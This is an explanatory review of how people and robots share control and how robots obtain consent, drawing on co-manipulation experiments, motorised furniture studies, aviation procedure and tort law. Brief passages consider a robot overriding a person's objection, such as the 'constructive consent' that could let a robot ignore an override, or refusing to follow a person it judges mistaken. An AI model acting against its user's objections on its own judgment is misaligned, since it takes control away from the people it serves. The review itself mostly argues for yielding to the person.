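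Mörtl and colleagues compared a fixed division of effort between person and robot with two that changed as the person pushed. One adjusted the robot's share continuously, and the other switched it between set levels. The changing divisions did clearly better on objective measures, but there was a trade-off between these measures and participants' own ratings.

One likely reason is that a change in the robot's share alters how the table feels to the person. If the robot drops from 15 newtons to 5 while the table still needs 20, the person has to supply another 10 newtons or the table slows down. The change may help overall and still be an unpleasant surprise. A robot that changes roles less often may be easier to work with even if it saves the person less effort, and measuring completion time alone would miss this.

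### Detecting a disagreement from force

A robot could limit the consequences of a disagreement if it detected one early and stopped pushing. *Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that does this while it and a person move a 2.5-kilogram box. Sensors on the box measure the force each partner applies.

The robot starts as a follower because it has no information about where the person wants to go. Once the direction of the person's push has settled, the robot extends a line in that direction to the edge of its workspace, takes the endpoint as the target and starts pulling towards it. Its controller adds the person's push to the robot's pull and moves the box at about 1.7 centimetres per second for each newton of the total. If the person pushed with 10 newtons and the robot pulled with 6 in the opposite direction,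 the box would settle at about 7 centimetres per second. It would move at about 17 if the robot stopped pulling, and at about 27 if the robot pulled with 6 newtons in the person's direction.

While the robot is pulling, software classifies the interaction as one of three patterns. In harmony, both partners are moving the box towards the same place. In a conflict over direction, they have different targets. In a conflict over parking, they agree on the direction, but the person wants to stop before or after the robot's target. When the software detects either conflict, the robot gradually reduces its pull to zero and follows the person. After a conflict over direction, it starts helping again once the person's new direction has settled.

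The software bases this classification on 30 numbers, called features, which it calculates from the forces and twists on the box. It splits each partner's force into a part along the combined force and a part at right angles to it, and the two parts at right angles cancel. For example, if the person pushes east with 10 newtons and the robot pushes north with 10 newtons, the combined force is about 14 newtons to the north-east. Each partner contributes about 7 newtons to this and uses another 7 to cancel the other's sideways push. The features measure how efficiently each partner and the pair use their force, how much of it goes into negotiation, and how similar the two forces are. There are five features for force and five for twist in each of three planes.

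A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, learned to recognise the three patterns from recordings of eight people. It classified 88.82% of the test data correctly. The robot acts on the most common answer in a window of 20 classifications, so a brief mistake is less likely to make it change roles.

The test data came from the same eight people as the training data, although from different trials. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would work with a stranger, who might push more gently or hesitate more.

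Opposing forces don't always mean that the partners disagree. Al-Saadi and colleagues found that the robot's measured force sometimes pointed against the direction of movement even when both partners had the same target. They attribute this to delays in each partner's reaction to the other. A robot that gave way whenever the forces opposed each other would therefore keep yielding when there was no conflict. This is one reason to use machine learning instead. As with tugs during a handover, a rule that required the opposition to last for some time might also avoid the problem, but the study leaves that comparison to future work.

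### How much effort yielding saves

Six people then worked with three versions of the robot. The passive version always followed the person. The stubborn version kept pulling towards a fixed target whatever the person did. The third version helped when the partners were in harmony and yielded when it detected a conflict.

With the yielding robot, people used 42.65% less force on average than with the passive robot and 30.6% less than with the stubborn one. Its advantage over the stubborn robot was largest when the target changed. When there was no conflict, people used less force with the stubborn robot, because it had the right target from the start and didn't need guidance.

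People used 46.27% less power (force multiplied by speed) with the yielding robot than with the passive one, but only 4.94% less than with the stubborn one. Most of the energy saving therefore came from having a robot that helped move the object. Yielding mainly spared people from pushing hard against the robot.

With six participants, these percentages are rough estimates. The experiment also didn't measure how the robot felt to work with, which would be useful to know because people's preferences often differed from their performance in the experiments on changing roles.

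### When the person is mistaken

In this experiment, the robot was always right to yield, because it was wrong whenever it disagreed with the person. A screen showed the person the correct target, and the researchers created conflicts by giving the robot a different one.

At home, the person may be wrong. Suppose she is walking backwards with the box and steers towards a step that is hidden from her but clearly visible to the robot's camera. Her push would produce the same force reading as a push to steer around a chair. The classifier would correctly detect a conflict over direction, and the robot would follow her to the step.

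The robot can tell from force that the partners disagree, but it needs other information, such as a camera image of the step, to tell which of them is right. Al-Saadi and colleagues assumed that there were no obstacles and argued that the person could see and steer around any that appeared. That is reasonable for a small box on a table, but less so for a wardrobe that blocks the person's view.

Pushing back is not a very good way for the robot to tell her, because she would feel resistance but wouldn't know whether the robot had seen a step or was heading for the wrong shelf. She might also give in to a robot that was wrong, since people in the board experiment readily followed an active partner.

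It seems best for the robot to yield by default, because the person usually knows where she wants the box and a detour does little harm. If the robot has specific evidence of danger, such as a step in the way, it can slow the box down and tell her. This gives her time to reconsider without forcing the robot's route on her. It is harder to say whether the robot should ever refuse to move further.

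### Two pilots and two sidesticks

Airline pilots have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since each has a full set of controls. They are supposed to transfer control aloud so that both always know who is flying. In a common procedure, the pilot giving up control says "you have control", the other replies "I have control", and the first confirms it.

On many Airbus aircraft, each pilot flies with a sidestick, a small joystick at the side of the seat. The two sticks have no mechanical connection, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs, up to the limit of what one stick could command. A full push forward and a full pull back cancel out. If both pilots pull back halfway, the aircraft receives a full command to raise its nose.

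Lights and a synthetic voice warn the pilots of a dual input. Either pilot can take priority by holding down a button on their stick, which disables the other stick. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press gets priority.

The crew of Air France flight 447 had these protections in June 2009, when their Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The co-pilot flying from the right-hand seat made nose-up inputs, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

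About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot on the left said "controls to the left" and took priority. The co-pilot on the right took it back almost immediately without saying so. Roughly two minutes later, as the aircraft fell through about 10,000 feet, the flight recorder registered both pilots using their sticks at once. The co-pilot on the right then told his colleague to take the controls. The recording ended less than a minute later.

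The stall had begun before the first exchange of priority, so the dual inputs did not cause it. The BEA's account does show how pilots can keep competing for control even with a priority button within reach. Pressing the button determined whose stick worked, but it did not ensure that the other pilot had accepted the change.

The controller in the box experiment also adds the two partners' inputs, but the person, unlike the Airbus pilots, can feel her partner pulling the other way. She doesn't have a priority button, though. One on her handle could set the robot's pull to zero while she held it down, with the arm still supporting the box. That would remove the robot's −6 newtons without a classifier having to recognise the conflict, but she would have to find the button while holding a box with both hands.

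## How can a machine announce that it wants to move something, and how can a person decline?

Airline procedure requires pilots to announce a change of control before it happens. A motorised object can give similar notice without speech by making a small movement before a large one, which gives the person a chance to object. This is useful even between perfectly cooperative partners, who, as Hart, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation*, still run into problems when they don't know enough about what the other will do.

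### A word game with motorised letters

Researchers have studied this with a tabletop word game. It has four pillars in a row, each with four Hebrew letters and a blank side. A player turns the pillars by hand to spell words, and motors can also turn them.

In *TUI as Social Entity* (2021), Zuckerman, Sadka and colleagues had 23 people play a spelling game in two ways on a tangible user interface (TUI), a computer control that people handle as a physical object. The player or the device's motors turned pillars to set the letters. When they took turns, the player spelled a word and then the device spelled one, using letters typed by a hidden researcher. When they acted together, the player set the first letters and the motors completed the word. If the player did not start turning the last pillar within 0.3 seconds of setting the one before it, the motors turned it.

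Of the 23 players, 21 felt that taking turns was like a competition, and 19 felt that acting together was like a collaboration. But 19 players also said they had to fight for control when they acted together with the device. One of them spelled words backwards so that the motors wouldn't complete them. Ten players sometimes let the device lead. Overall, 12 players preferred taking turns, 7 preferred acting together and 4 wanted a mixture.

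In a later paper, Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that players had lacked control in both arrangements. The 2021 interviews support this only for acting together. Just four people mentioned control when discussing taking turns, and their comments were positive. But they didn't get help with a word they were stuck on, because the device used its turn to spell its own word.

A delay of 0.3 seconds is far too short to tell whether a player is stuck or about to turn the last pillar. Some players already had a word in mind when the motors spelled a different one. Twelve players wanted the device to adapt to them, for example by helping only when they couldn't find a word.

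Better performance doesn't necessarily make up for this loss of control. Zuckerman and colleagues describe PICO, a tabletop system from 2007 that could push against a disc while a person was moving it. Its users performed better with this help, but the lack of control frustrated them.

### Timers and a lean

For the 2022 version of the game, Zuckerman and colleagues first watched how five pairs of people negotiated control while silently spelling words together on the unplugged device. Participants pinched their fingers to ask their partner to wait, turned up their palms when they had no idea, and pointed at themselves or their partner to show who should act next.

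The pillars can only spin and lean, so the team translated the most common gestures into those movements. A full spin meant "let's start again". A slow lean towards the player replaced pointing and signalled that the device was about to take control.

The device then worked as follows:

1. The player turns the first pillar. The software starts with the setting "maintain control", which leaves the pillars to her.
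2. The setting changes to "release control" if she turns one pillar for 5 seconds without choosing a letter, or leaves the next pillar untouched for 3 seconds.
3. The pillar leans towards her.
4. If she turns it within 4 seconds, the setting returns to "maintain control" and the timers start again.
5. If she does nothing for 4 seconds, the motors turn the pillar to a letter that can form a valid word.

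The team chose the 5-second and 3-second limits by watching players in two sets of ten short sessions. Players who were still thinking tended to hold a pillar and turn it slowly, but after about 5 seconds they were usually ready for help.

Five seconds of undecided turning therefore counts as a wish for help before the pillar leans, but any turn afterwards counts as a refusal. This seems reasonable, because the software has to infer what the player wants until the lean gives her a specific offer to respond to. It is harder to say whether doing nothing amounts to agreement.

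The lean shows which pillar will move but not which letter the device will choose, so a player can't accept an R and decline a T. If she has a word in mind, she has to keep the device from moving the pillar or risk getting a letter she doesn't want.

Asking first also takes time. If a player wants help with the last three letters of a word and leaves each pillar alone, she waits 7 seconds per letter, or 21 seconds, compared with 9 seconds without the signal.

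### What happened with the signal

Twenty-four students played for three minutes with the signal and three minutes without it, and half of them played with the signal first. Nobody told them what the lean meant. The version without the signal used the same 5-second and 3-second timers, but it turned the pillar as soon as either timer reached its limit, and the player couldn't stop it. The students then chose one version to play again.

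| | With the signal | Without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to play this version again | 17 | 6 |
| Complained about a lack of control | 1 | 18 |
| Described poor teamwork | 4 | 12 |
| Average likability (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.28 |

The paper does not give the remaining participant's choice. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur about 3.5% of the time. Those who chose the version without the signal found it more challenging or thought it helped them make more words. One found the leaning distracting. The researchers relied on interviews and a questionnaire, so the study does not show which version helped people spell more words.

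The likability result is harder to interpret. Zuckerman and colleagues report F(1,22) = 4.75, p = 0.04. The F statistic compares the difference between two averages with the variation in the ratings. The second number in brackets depends on the number of participants and how the researchers compared them. If all 24 people had rated both versions, a paired comparison would give 23 (24 − 1). The reported 22 (24 − 2) fits a comparison of two separate groups of 12.

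The questionnaire appears in the procedure only after the first round, so each person probably rated only the version they had just played. Even then, with 12 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations (0.5 and 0.6) give an F of about 10, not the reported 4.75. People may well have liked the signalling version more, but their choice of which version to play again is better evidence than these ratings, because they made it after trying both.

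The two versions differed in more than the signal. When a player completed an invalid or repeated word, the version without the signal changed the last letter itself, and sometimes earlier letters too. The signalling version left the letters alone and leaned repeatedly until the player changed one. One complaint about the version without the signal was that it "could always change my words". So some of the 18 complaints about control may be about the device undoing finished work rather than the lack of warning.

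Players with the signal also had four more seconds to think before the motors moved. A third version that waited just as long but gave no warning would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

It's also unclear how well people understood the lean. Fifteen participants spoke positively about the gestures, but one took them to mean that she should try again. That made sense after an invalid word, when doing nothing only led to another lean, but after a long pause in the middle of a word, doing nothing let the motors turn the pillar. A separate signal for each situation would probably have been clearer.

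Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that has to act in an emergency can't wait for a person to respond, and that they didn't test overriding the device once its motors had started. A player who realised after five seconds that she wanted a different letter had missed her chance to decline. In 2021, Zuckerman and colleagues had suggested a design that might avoid this problem, in which the machine proposes to take control by starting to move and the person holds the moving part to stop it. The player could then object during the movement, provided the motors were weak enough for her to hold the part still.

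### Hesitating over the same object

The lean comes before the robot acts, but sometimes a person and the robot are already reaching for the same object. If the robot simply stops, it avoids a collision, but the person may not know whether it is letting her go first or about to start again. She may stop too, leaving both waiting.

When two people's movements conflict, they often resolve it by hesitating, perhaps by slowing down or drawing a hand back a little. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) identified characteristic features of these movements and wrote software that reproduces them in a robot. In an experiment with people, the hesitating robot did better than one that only stopped.

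*Negotiating with robots* (2017), an earlier doctoral thesis by Moon, describes experiments designed so that a person and a robot often needed the same thing at the same moment. The results suggest that negotiating through hesitation can settle these conflicts faster and significantly improve task outcomes, without making the robot less safe for the person.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the robot remaining ready to act. It can continue if the person pulls back and give way if she keeps reaching. To decline, she only has to keep reaching, which is about as easy as turning a letter pillar. But stopping is a fairly weak alternative to test against, and the comparison doesn't show that hesitating is better than always letting the person go first, which might work just as well when the robot has something else to do in the meantime.

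A robot can also influence a person's timing without moving its arm. In other experiments in the thesis, a cue such as the robot's gaze significantly affected when people reached to take an object from it.

### Interrupting a machine that is talking

When a machine is speaking, a person can try to stop it by talking over it. According to *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025), most voice assistants use software that detects whether anyone is speaking. The assistant replies after a long enough silence, and breaks off if the software detects speech while the assistant is talking.

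This makes it easy to interrupt the assistant, including by accident. A listener may murmur "uh huh" to encourage the assistant to continue, but it stops talking and responds to the murmur.

Rudaz and colleagues analysed recordings of museum visitors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in 2022. They also studied people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper. In both settings, people changed how they spoke because anything they said might trigger an unwanted reply.

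The silence rule has the same weakness as the 0.3-second delay in the word game, because a pause may mean that someone is still thinking. Rudaz and colleagues cite work on people with dementia, whose short mid-sentence pauses often made the voice assistant start talking. A longer delay would help them but slow every conversation. Some newer systems use tone of voice, wording or gaze to predict when a speaker will finish, but few commercial products used them in 2025.

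Rudaz and colleagues describe an experiment by Cumbal and colleagues that compared three ways for a machine to respond when someone interrupts it: ignoring the interruption, yielding immediately and acknowledging it. The response affected how people saw the machine's personality, how long they spoke and how easily they interrupted it. If a robot ignores a person's first objection, she may therefore object less often later, even if she still disagrees with what it is doing.

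Speech would be a convenient way to decline a movement when the person's hands are full. Some people in the shelf-filling experiment tried it when they told the robot to let go of an object. But a robot that paused whenever it heard a voice would be tiresome for two people chatting while they carried a table with it. The robot would need to distinguish "wait" from ordinary conversation and respond quickly to "wait".

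### A lamp and a moving office wall

The word game lasted only a few minutes, whereas people may live with a motorised object for years. Most people who lived with the shape-changing lamp *MoLux* for four days preferred negotiated control to direct or indirect control. This suggests that people can enjoy sharing control of an object outside a laboratory, but a lamp is an easy case because taking the wrong shape does little harm and the person can change it back.

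Larger furniture is more intrusive, but there is a good reason to motorise it. According to *Research Challenges for Adaptive Architecture* (2024), people rarely use movable partitions and similar furniture in shared buildings, mainly because moving them takes effort and time and can be socially embarrassing.

In *Manifesting Architectural Subspaces with Two Mobile Robotic Partitions*, Balci, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested motorised partitions with nine groups of three office workers. Each partition was about two metres tall, and a hidden researcher chose where it went. In some trials, the researcher used the partitions to try to persuade workers who were having a meeting to move to another part of the room, either by making the partitions gesture repeatedly or by using them to open and close an enclosed space.

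Workers preferred the opening and closing because it was less intrusive and they could still understand it. They could decline by staying where they were. It is harder to decline when a partition is moving to enclose your desk. These partitions had handles and two emergency stop buttons, but a worker had to get up to reach one. The partitions moved at no more than 5 centimetres per second, so a two-metre journey took at least 40 seconds. At that speed, people have plenty of warning if they notice a partition start to move.

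In *Eliciting Understandable Architectonic Gestures for Robotic Furniture through Co-Design Improvisation*, Nguyen, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) asked 15 experts, including animators, choreographers, architects and robot developers, how a robotic partition could announce its movements. The experts designed gestures by pushing a switched-off partition around an office.

One suggestion was for the partition to move halfway to its destination, pause so that the person could see the benefit, and then continue. If sunlight were shining on her screen, for example, she might see the partition's shadow start to cover it. Unlike the leaning pillar, this shows her what the movement will achieve. A preview of a learned policy's next movement could do the same for a robot arm.

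Some experts proposed that the partition get a person to move by attracting her attention, indicating a direction and waiting for her to follow. If she stayed put, it would eventually return to its original position. Doing nothing would therefore count as declining, the opposite of the rule in the word game.

Other gestures imitated people, such as waving or shaking the head. The experts thought that newcomers might need training or even a handbook to understand these, and that people from different cultures might interpret them differently. They also worried that a gesture could distract people or look like a malfunction. The experts were confident that people would notice and understand changes in the space, but none of this has been tested on ordinary office workers.

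People may also not realise that a piece of furniture can move. Nguyen (2026), in *When Architectural Spaces Start to Act*, describes robotic benches in a public space. Passers-by could mistake them for ordinary benches and be startled when they moved, while people who had seen a bench interact with somebody else expected it to move for them too. A bench that moved regularly just to remind people that it can would be exhausting to live with, so a small permanent mark or light might be better.

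Nguyen also argues that people need a say in where the furniture ends up, not just in how it moves. A partition may move slowly and predictably and still block someone's view for the rest of the afternoon. People have to be able to decline even after the movement ends, for instance by sending the partition back.

### When a signal is worth the wait

A signal slows the machine down, so it isn't worth giving one before every movement. Suppose a person would object to a movement with probability *q*, and manages to prevent it in a fraction *c* of those cases. If an unwanted movement costs *U* and waiting for her response costs *W*, the signal is worth giving when

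*c* · *q* · *U* > *W*

If an unwanted movement is ten times as bad as the wait, and she can prevent 80% of the movements she objects to, the machine should signal whenever the chance of an objection is above 12.5%. If she can prevent only 20% of them, the threshold rises to 50%. The formula leaves out the benefit of not being startled, which is a reason to signal somewhat more often. It also assumes the machine has time to wait, which it doesn't if it has to catch a falling object.

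The fraction *c* depends partly on how early the signal comes. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice a signal and decide, then 0.5 seconds to object, and the machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a two-second warning is 0.3 seconds too short. The four seconds in the word game were probably enough for someone already looking at the pillars. Someone walking backwards with a box might never see the robot lean. She would be more likely to notice a slight sideways pull through the box, but it would have to feel different from the ordinary bumps of carrying it.

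She also has to understand the signal without instruction, especially if she is a visitor or a bystander. The safest signal is probably the start of the movement itself, because it shows where the object is going and nobody has to learn a code. If the robot eases the box slightly to the left and pauses, she can guess that it wants to turn left.

Finally, declining has to be easy, both physically and socially. In the word game, players only had to keep turning the pillar. Someone carrying a box could decline a turn by continuing to push straight ahead, without letting go to find a button. If people feel embarrassed about moving an office partition themselves, they may also be reluctant to stop one that is moving to help a colleague.

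A refusal also has to last. In the word game, turning the pillar only restarted the timers, so a player who was still undecided could get another lean five seconds later. That is tolerable for a few minutes of play, but if a robot keeps asking to move someone's chair, each refusal becomes more tiresome, and the person may give in just to stop the requests. The robot would do better to wait until something relevant has changed, such as sunlight reaching the person's screen, before asking again.

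## When does a robot have a person's consent to act?

In the word game, a player who did nothing for four seconds got whatever letter the device chose. That does little harm, but a care robot that took silence for agreement might start washing someone who didn't want to be washed. The law has a more developed account of what counts as consent than robotics does.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, base their account of consent on tort law, under which people can sue over harm to themselves or their property. The same act can be wrong or acceptable depending on whether the person affected consented to it. A stranger who walks into someone's dining room is trespassing, but he is a guest if the homeowner invited him.

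Consent in this sense is a state of mind. A person consents when she is willing to let something happen, and her words and gestures are only evidence of that willingness.

### A waiter and a plate

A waiter who clears a diner's plate may be relying on any of four kinds of consent:

| Kind of consent | Is the diner willing? | What the waiter relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Express (explicit) | Yes | She says "You may take my plate" |
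| Inferred (implied) | Yes | She pushes the plate away and leans back |
| Apparent | No, but the waiter reasonably thinks so | She has put her knife and fork together by chance |
| Presumed | She hasn't considered it, and the waiter knows this | She would very probably agree if he asked |

Sarathy and colleagues use this case to show how much a robot waiter would have to notice. Diners seldom ask anyone to take a plate, so the robot would have to judge whether a diner has finished from the cutlery, the position of the plate and her posture. It would also have to notice if she picked up her fork again, because nobody could then reasonably think she had finished.

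A waiter is right to take a diner's plate if he has her express or inferred consent. Apparent consent only excuses him, because she has still lost food she wanted. A robot that mistakes apparent consent for actual consent should give the plate back, even if the mistake was reasonable.

A "reasonable belief" is also harder to define for a robot, because its designer has to choose how sure the software must be before the arm moves. If the cutlery is a reliable sign 95% of the time and the robot clears 200 plates a day on that basis, it will take about ten plates from people who are still eating.

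Presumed consent matters most in emergencies. Someone who pushes a child out of the way of traffic is not liable even if the child breaks an arm. Outside emergencies, it covers only minor, customary contact, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. The law also recognises a rare fifth kind, constructive consent, which applies even when the person objects. For example, a police officer may keep a driver at the scene of an accident even if the driver demands to leave. A robot that relied on constructive consent could ignore an override, so it needs a much stronger justification than one that acts on a guess about what someone would want.

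The paper reports no experiment, so it can't show how often people would accept a robot's guesses. Sarathy and colleagues also warn that an act people in one culture presume to be acceptable may need permission in another.

### Being touched

In *An investigation of responses to robot-initiated touch in a nursing context*, Chen, King and colleagues had a robotic nurse touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people, in four groups of 14. The robot told them, either before or after the touch, that it was cleaning the arm or that it was comforting them.

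On average, people responded favourably to the first touch. They liked it better when they thought the robot was cleaning their arm than when they thought it was comforting them, although the contact was the same. Consent to touch therefore probably applies only to a particular purpose, so a patient who lets a robot wash her arm hasn't agreed to have it stroke her arm afterwards.

In one experiment, people responded less favourably to a robot's touch when it warned them first. In *How do people respond to being touched by a robotic nurse*, an article about the experiment, Chen suggests that the robot's voice may have startled them, but calls the results "generally inconclusive". The robot announced what it would do without asking permission, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike being asked.

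### Having one's belongings moved

Permission to clean a room doesn't extend to throwing away everything in it. In another of Sarathy and colleagues' cases, a cleaner in a hospital patient's room throws away the empty food containers and some of the greeting cards. The patient owned both, but letting a cleaner in implies consent only to the removal of the containers. A robot that recognised rubbish only by shape and position might well throw away the cards too.

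It is sometimes better for a robot to leave an object alone than to ask whether to throw it away. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a cleaner might cause offence just by asking whether to throw away a get-well card, because the question suggests that the card could be rubbish.

Consent can also depend on where an object is. Two people sharing a library table may each arrange their own books as they like, as long as the books stay on their own side. A robot tidying a shared desk would need to account for this unmarked boundary.

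### Having one's own body moved

A machine that moves a person's limbs needs a more demanding kind of consent, because she would normally use her body to object. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Design of Shared Bodily Control via Exoskeleton-based Play* with 16 volunteers aged 21 to 30. Each wore an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that could bend and straighten one elbow. They played three games and then gave interviews of about 40 minutes.

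In Proxy Pong, the exoskeleton moved the player's dominant arm to hit a virtual ball, with no action needed from the player. In DualForce Pong, it moved the non-dominant arm, and the player competed against it with the free one. In SyncedWings, the player flapped both arms to fly a bird. The exoskeleton copied the free arm until the bird was about to hit a pipe, then moved the arm it controlled differently to avoid the crash.

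All 16 players felt some loss of control. Ten preferred working with the exoskeleton to competing against it, and many were willing to give up control if it improved their score or made the game more fun. But several set conditions. One didn't mind sharing control as long as they understood the computer's intentions, and another thought that humans "should retain ultimate authority". The second player also said, "I imagined it would support me, not override me." This player had evidently agreed to let the exoskeleton assist a movement but not replace it.

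These were young volunteers playing short games, so their tolerance is little evidence of what someone who depends on such a device to eat would accept. They could also resist or stop the device fairly easily. The motor pushed on the forearm with about 45 newtons, enough to move it smoothly as long as the player did not resist, and a stop button cut the power. According to the paper, players could press the button with their dominant hand, but in Proxy Pong the exoskeleton was moving that arm, so a button for the free hand would have made more sense.

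Electrical muscle stimulation is harder to resist. It passes a current through the skin to make a muscle contract, as in the device that closes the wearer's hand on a falling ruler. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test this method, but they warn that users cannot easily resist the contraction and may find it more coercive when it serves a goal they don't share. One solution would be to let the current flow only while the wearer holds down a switch with the other hand, so that she could withdraw her consent by letting go.

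### Four people and a robotic cabinet

For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), Lee, Seo and colleagues asked four adults in their 70s and 80s when furniture should move on its own. In the first of two rounds of interviews, which covered daily routines, the participants described forgetting where they kept things, missing medication and getting tired from carrying laundry.

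In the second round, the same four participants watched short videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carried objects. The interviewers explained each function's purpose, described situations at home, and asked how the furniture should be triggered. The participants frequently asked for confirmation before a drawer closed or the furniture moved, mainly to avoid surprise and injury. One wanted to hear in advance how the cart would move, and another wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers.

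They didn't want to have to confirm every action. All four wanted the cart to come automatically when their hands were full, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open by itself with a spoken reminder. But one of them wanted the cart to come over as a seat only when asked. So the same person may want a cart to come unasked in one situation and wait for an instruction in another.

The study is a workshop position paper, and its four participants are too few to show how common these preferences are. They watched a video but did not use the furniture during the interviews, and they might favour confirmation less if they had to answer repeated requests. The scenarios already included confirmation steps, so some answers may echo what the interviewers described. The request about closing drawers still makes sense despite the small sample, because a closing drawer can trap a hand.

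### Is silence after a warning consent?

Suppose a robot says "I'm going to move your chair", waits, and hears nothing. Silence is good evidence of consent only if four conditions hold:

1. The person noticed the warning.
2. She understood what would happen.
3. She had time to object, and a way of doing so.
4. Objecting would have cost her nothing.

A short calculation shows why these conditions matter. Let *w* be the probability that she was willing before the robot said anything, and *r* the probability that she would object if she were unwilling. If willing people stay silent, the probability that a silent person is willing is

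*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose *w* is 80%. If each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, *r* is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The probability that she is willing then rises to 92% if she stays silent. If she could never have objected, *r* is zero, and her silence after the warning leaves the probability at 80%.

A robot that warns a sleeping man before moving his blanket still has only whatever permission he gave while awake. It might also rely on presumed consent in an emergency, but not just to finish tidying.

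A distracted person may hear a warning without taking it in. If she is on the phone, the robot could wait until she looks at it, or begin with a movement small enough to undo. A louder warning might get her attention but might also startle her, as the nursing robot may have done.

Dementia can undermine several conditions for consent at once. A person may hear the warning but not connect it with the machine beside her, or forget it before the movement begins. The robot may also mistake a pause in her answer for silence, as voice assistants do. Consent is not legally valid if the person lacks the mental capacity to make the decision, so even a clear "yes" may not be enough. Her ability to decide can vary with the time of day and the complexity of the choice, so a permanent label in the robot's settings is a poor substitute for judgement. But the robot should normally stop if she pushes its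 hand away, because she can show that she dislikes what is happening without following an explanation.

Someone who moves or speaks slowly may understand the robot's question but run out of time to answer. If she needs six seconds and the robot treats four seconds without a reply as consent, it will count her as agreeing every time. The robot should give her more time or require a "yes".

The fourth condition is easy to miss because it can fail even when the person is alert and quick. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing when her driver takes a route through a part of town she associates with past trauma. The driver might have a legal defense of apparent consent, but if she closes her eyes or turns away from the window, he ought to consider another route. She may have kept quiet to avoid explaining herself. A care-home resident might likewise put up with a robot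 for fear of seeming difficult, and a factory worker might do so because a manager is watching.

Silence can be enough consent for a robot to move a cushion when the person is alert and watching. The robot should need a clear sign of agreement before it washes someone or moves their limbs.

### Changing one's mind halfway

A person can withdraw consent at any time, both because her body remains hers while the robot is working and because she can't know exactly how its grip will feel until it touches her. One exoskeleton player found the changes in force abrupt and rather unsettling, which no explanation beforehand could have fully conveyed. If a person's first "yes" were binding, she would have to put up with something she had never really been able to judge.

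The robot has to distinguish a withdrawal of consent from other replies. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a diner who holds her palm over her glass and says "not yet" when a waiter comes to pour wine. She is postponing her decision, so he may come back later. A plain "no" refuses the wine, and a "no" after she has agreed withdraws her consent. She might also agree only to a particular wine, in which case her consent doesn't cover any other.

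Once a person withdraws her consent, the robot has to stop pursuing the task. What else it should do depends on what it was doing. If it was wiping her arm, it should move away, because halting would leave the cloth pressed against her skin. If it had picked up her plate, it should put the plate back. A drawer closing on her fingers should reopen at once. A robot that has lifted her halfway out of bed should hold her steady and ask whether she would rather go back to the bed or on to the chair, unless waiting would hurt her.

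A person who tells a robot to stop moving a lamp may not want it put back, because she might like it where it is now. A good default is for the robot to halt, remove any unwanted pressure on her body, and then ask before returning an object. If she would have trouble finding an object again, the robot should offer to return it without waiting for her to ask. For example, someone with a poor memory may be unable to find glasses that the robot has moved.

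A robot has to get a person's clear consent before it takes a step that can't be undone, such as giving her a pill or throwing away her letters, because withdrawing consent afterward would be too late.

### Asking less often

One objection is that a robot that keeps asking for permission is useless. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that people cannot instruct a household robot on every action, and that giving a robot tasks can be a burden. They cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learned their habits to robots that needed constant instruction. Sarathy and colleagues likewise think that a care robot needn't seek approval for each motor movement.

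Asking too often may also make the answers less reliable. Someone who is asked for permission forty times a day will probably start saying yes without listening, and the robot can then infer little more from her express consent than from her silence.

But when a robot helps unprompted and guesses wrong, the person has to undo its work. Patel and Chernova tested earlier methods with a simulated user who adapted to the robot, and some created more work than they saved. A simulated user can't feel that the robot has overstepped with her belongings, so wrong guesses may burden real people more than the tests showed.

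A standing permission avoids many of these questions. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes recording who gave consent, for which actions, where, for how long and with what exceptions. For example, a resident might let a robot clear the kitchen table between eight and ten each morning, except for letters. By default, the robot could not pass this permission on to another robot.

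Haklidir also proposes a score that determines when the robot must ask again. In an example from a hospital, it is

0.4 × *I* + 0.2 × *T* + 0.2 × *D* + 0.2 × *A*

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. *I* is how irreversible the action is, *T* is how much of the permission's maximum lifetime has passed, *D* is how many robots have passed the task along, and *A* is how vague the original permission was. The robot asks again if the score exceeds 0.45.

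A patient has agreed to "daily care", and three hours later a bedside robot is about to give her oral medication. With *I* = 0.6, *T* = 0.375, *D* = 0.6 and *A* = 0.3, the score is 0.495, so the robot asks her first. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot would do that without asking.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows a weakness in adding them up. If the robot had brought the same medication immediately, *T* would have been zero and the score 0.42, low enough to proceed. For the first 72 minutes, the score alone would let the robot give the medication without asking. Haklidir's proposal also has a separate check, which seems more important than the score. It would catch this case because the patient's permission doesn't list medication.

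The robot must get fresh consent for any action that can't be undone, whatever the score, including throwing things away and touching a vulnerable person. A robot told to "keep the house tidy" would have to list the expired food it had found and ask before throwing it out. The rule would also have saved the hospital patient's greeting cards, though the robot would have had to ask about them.

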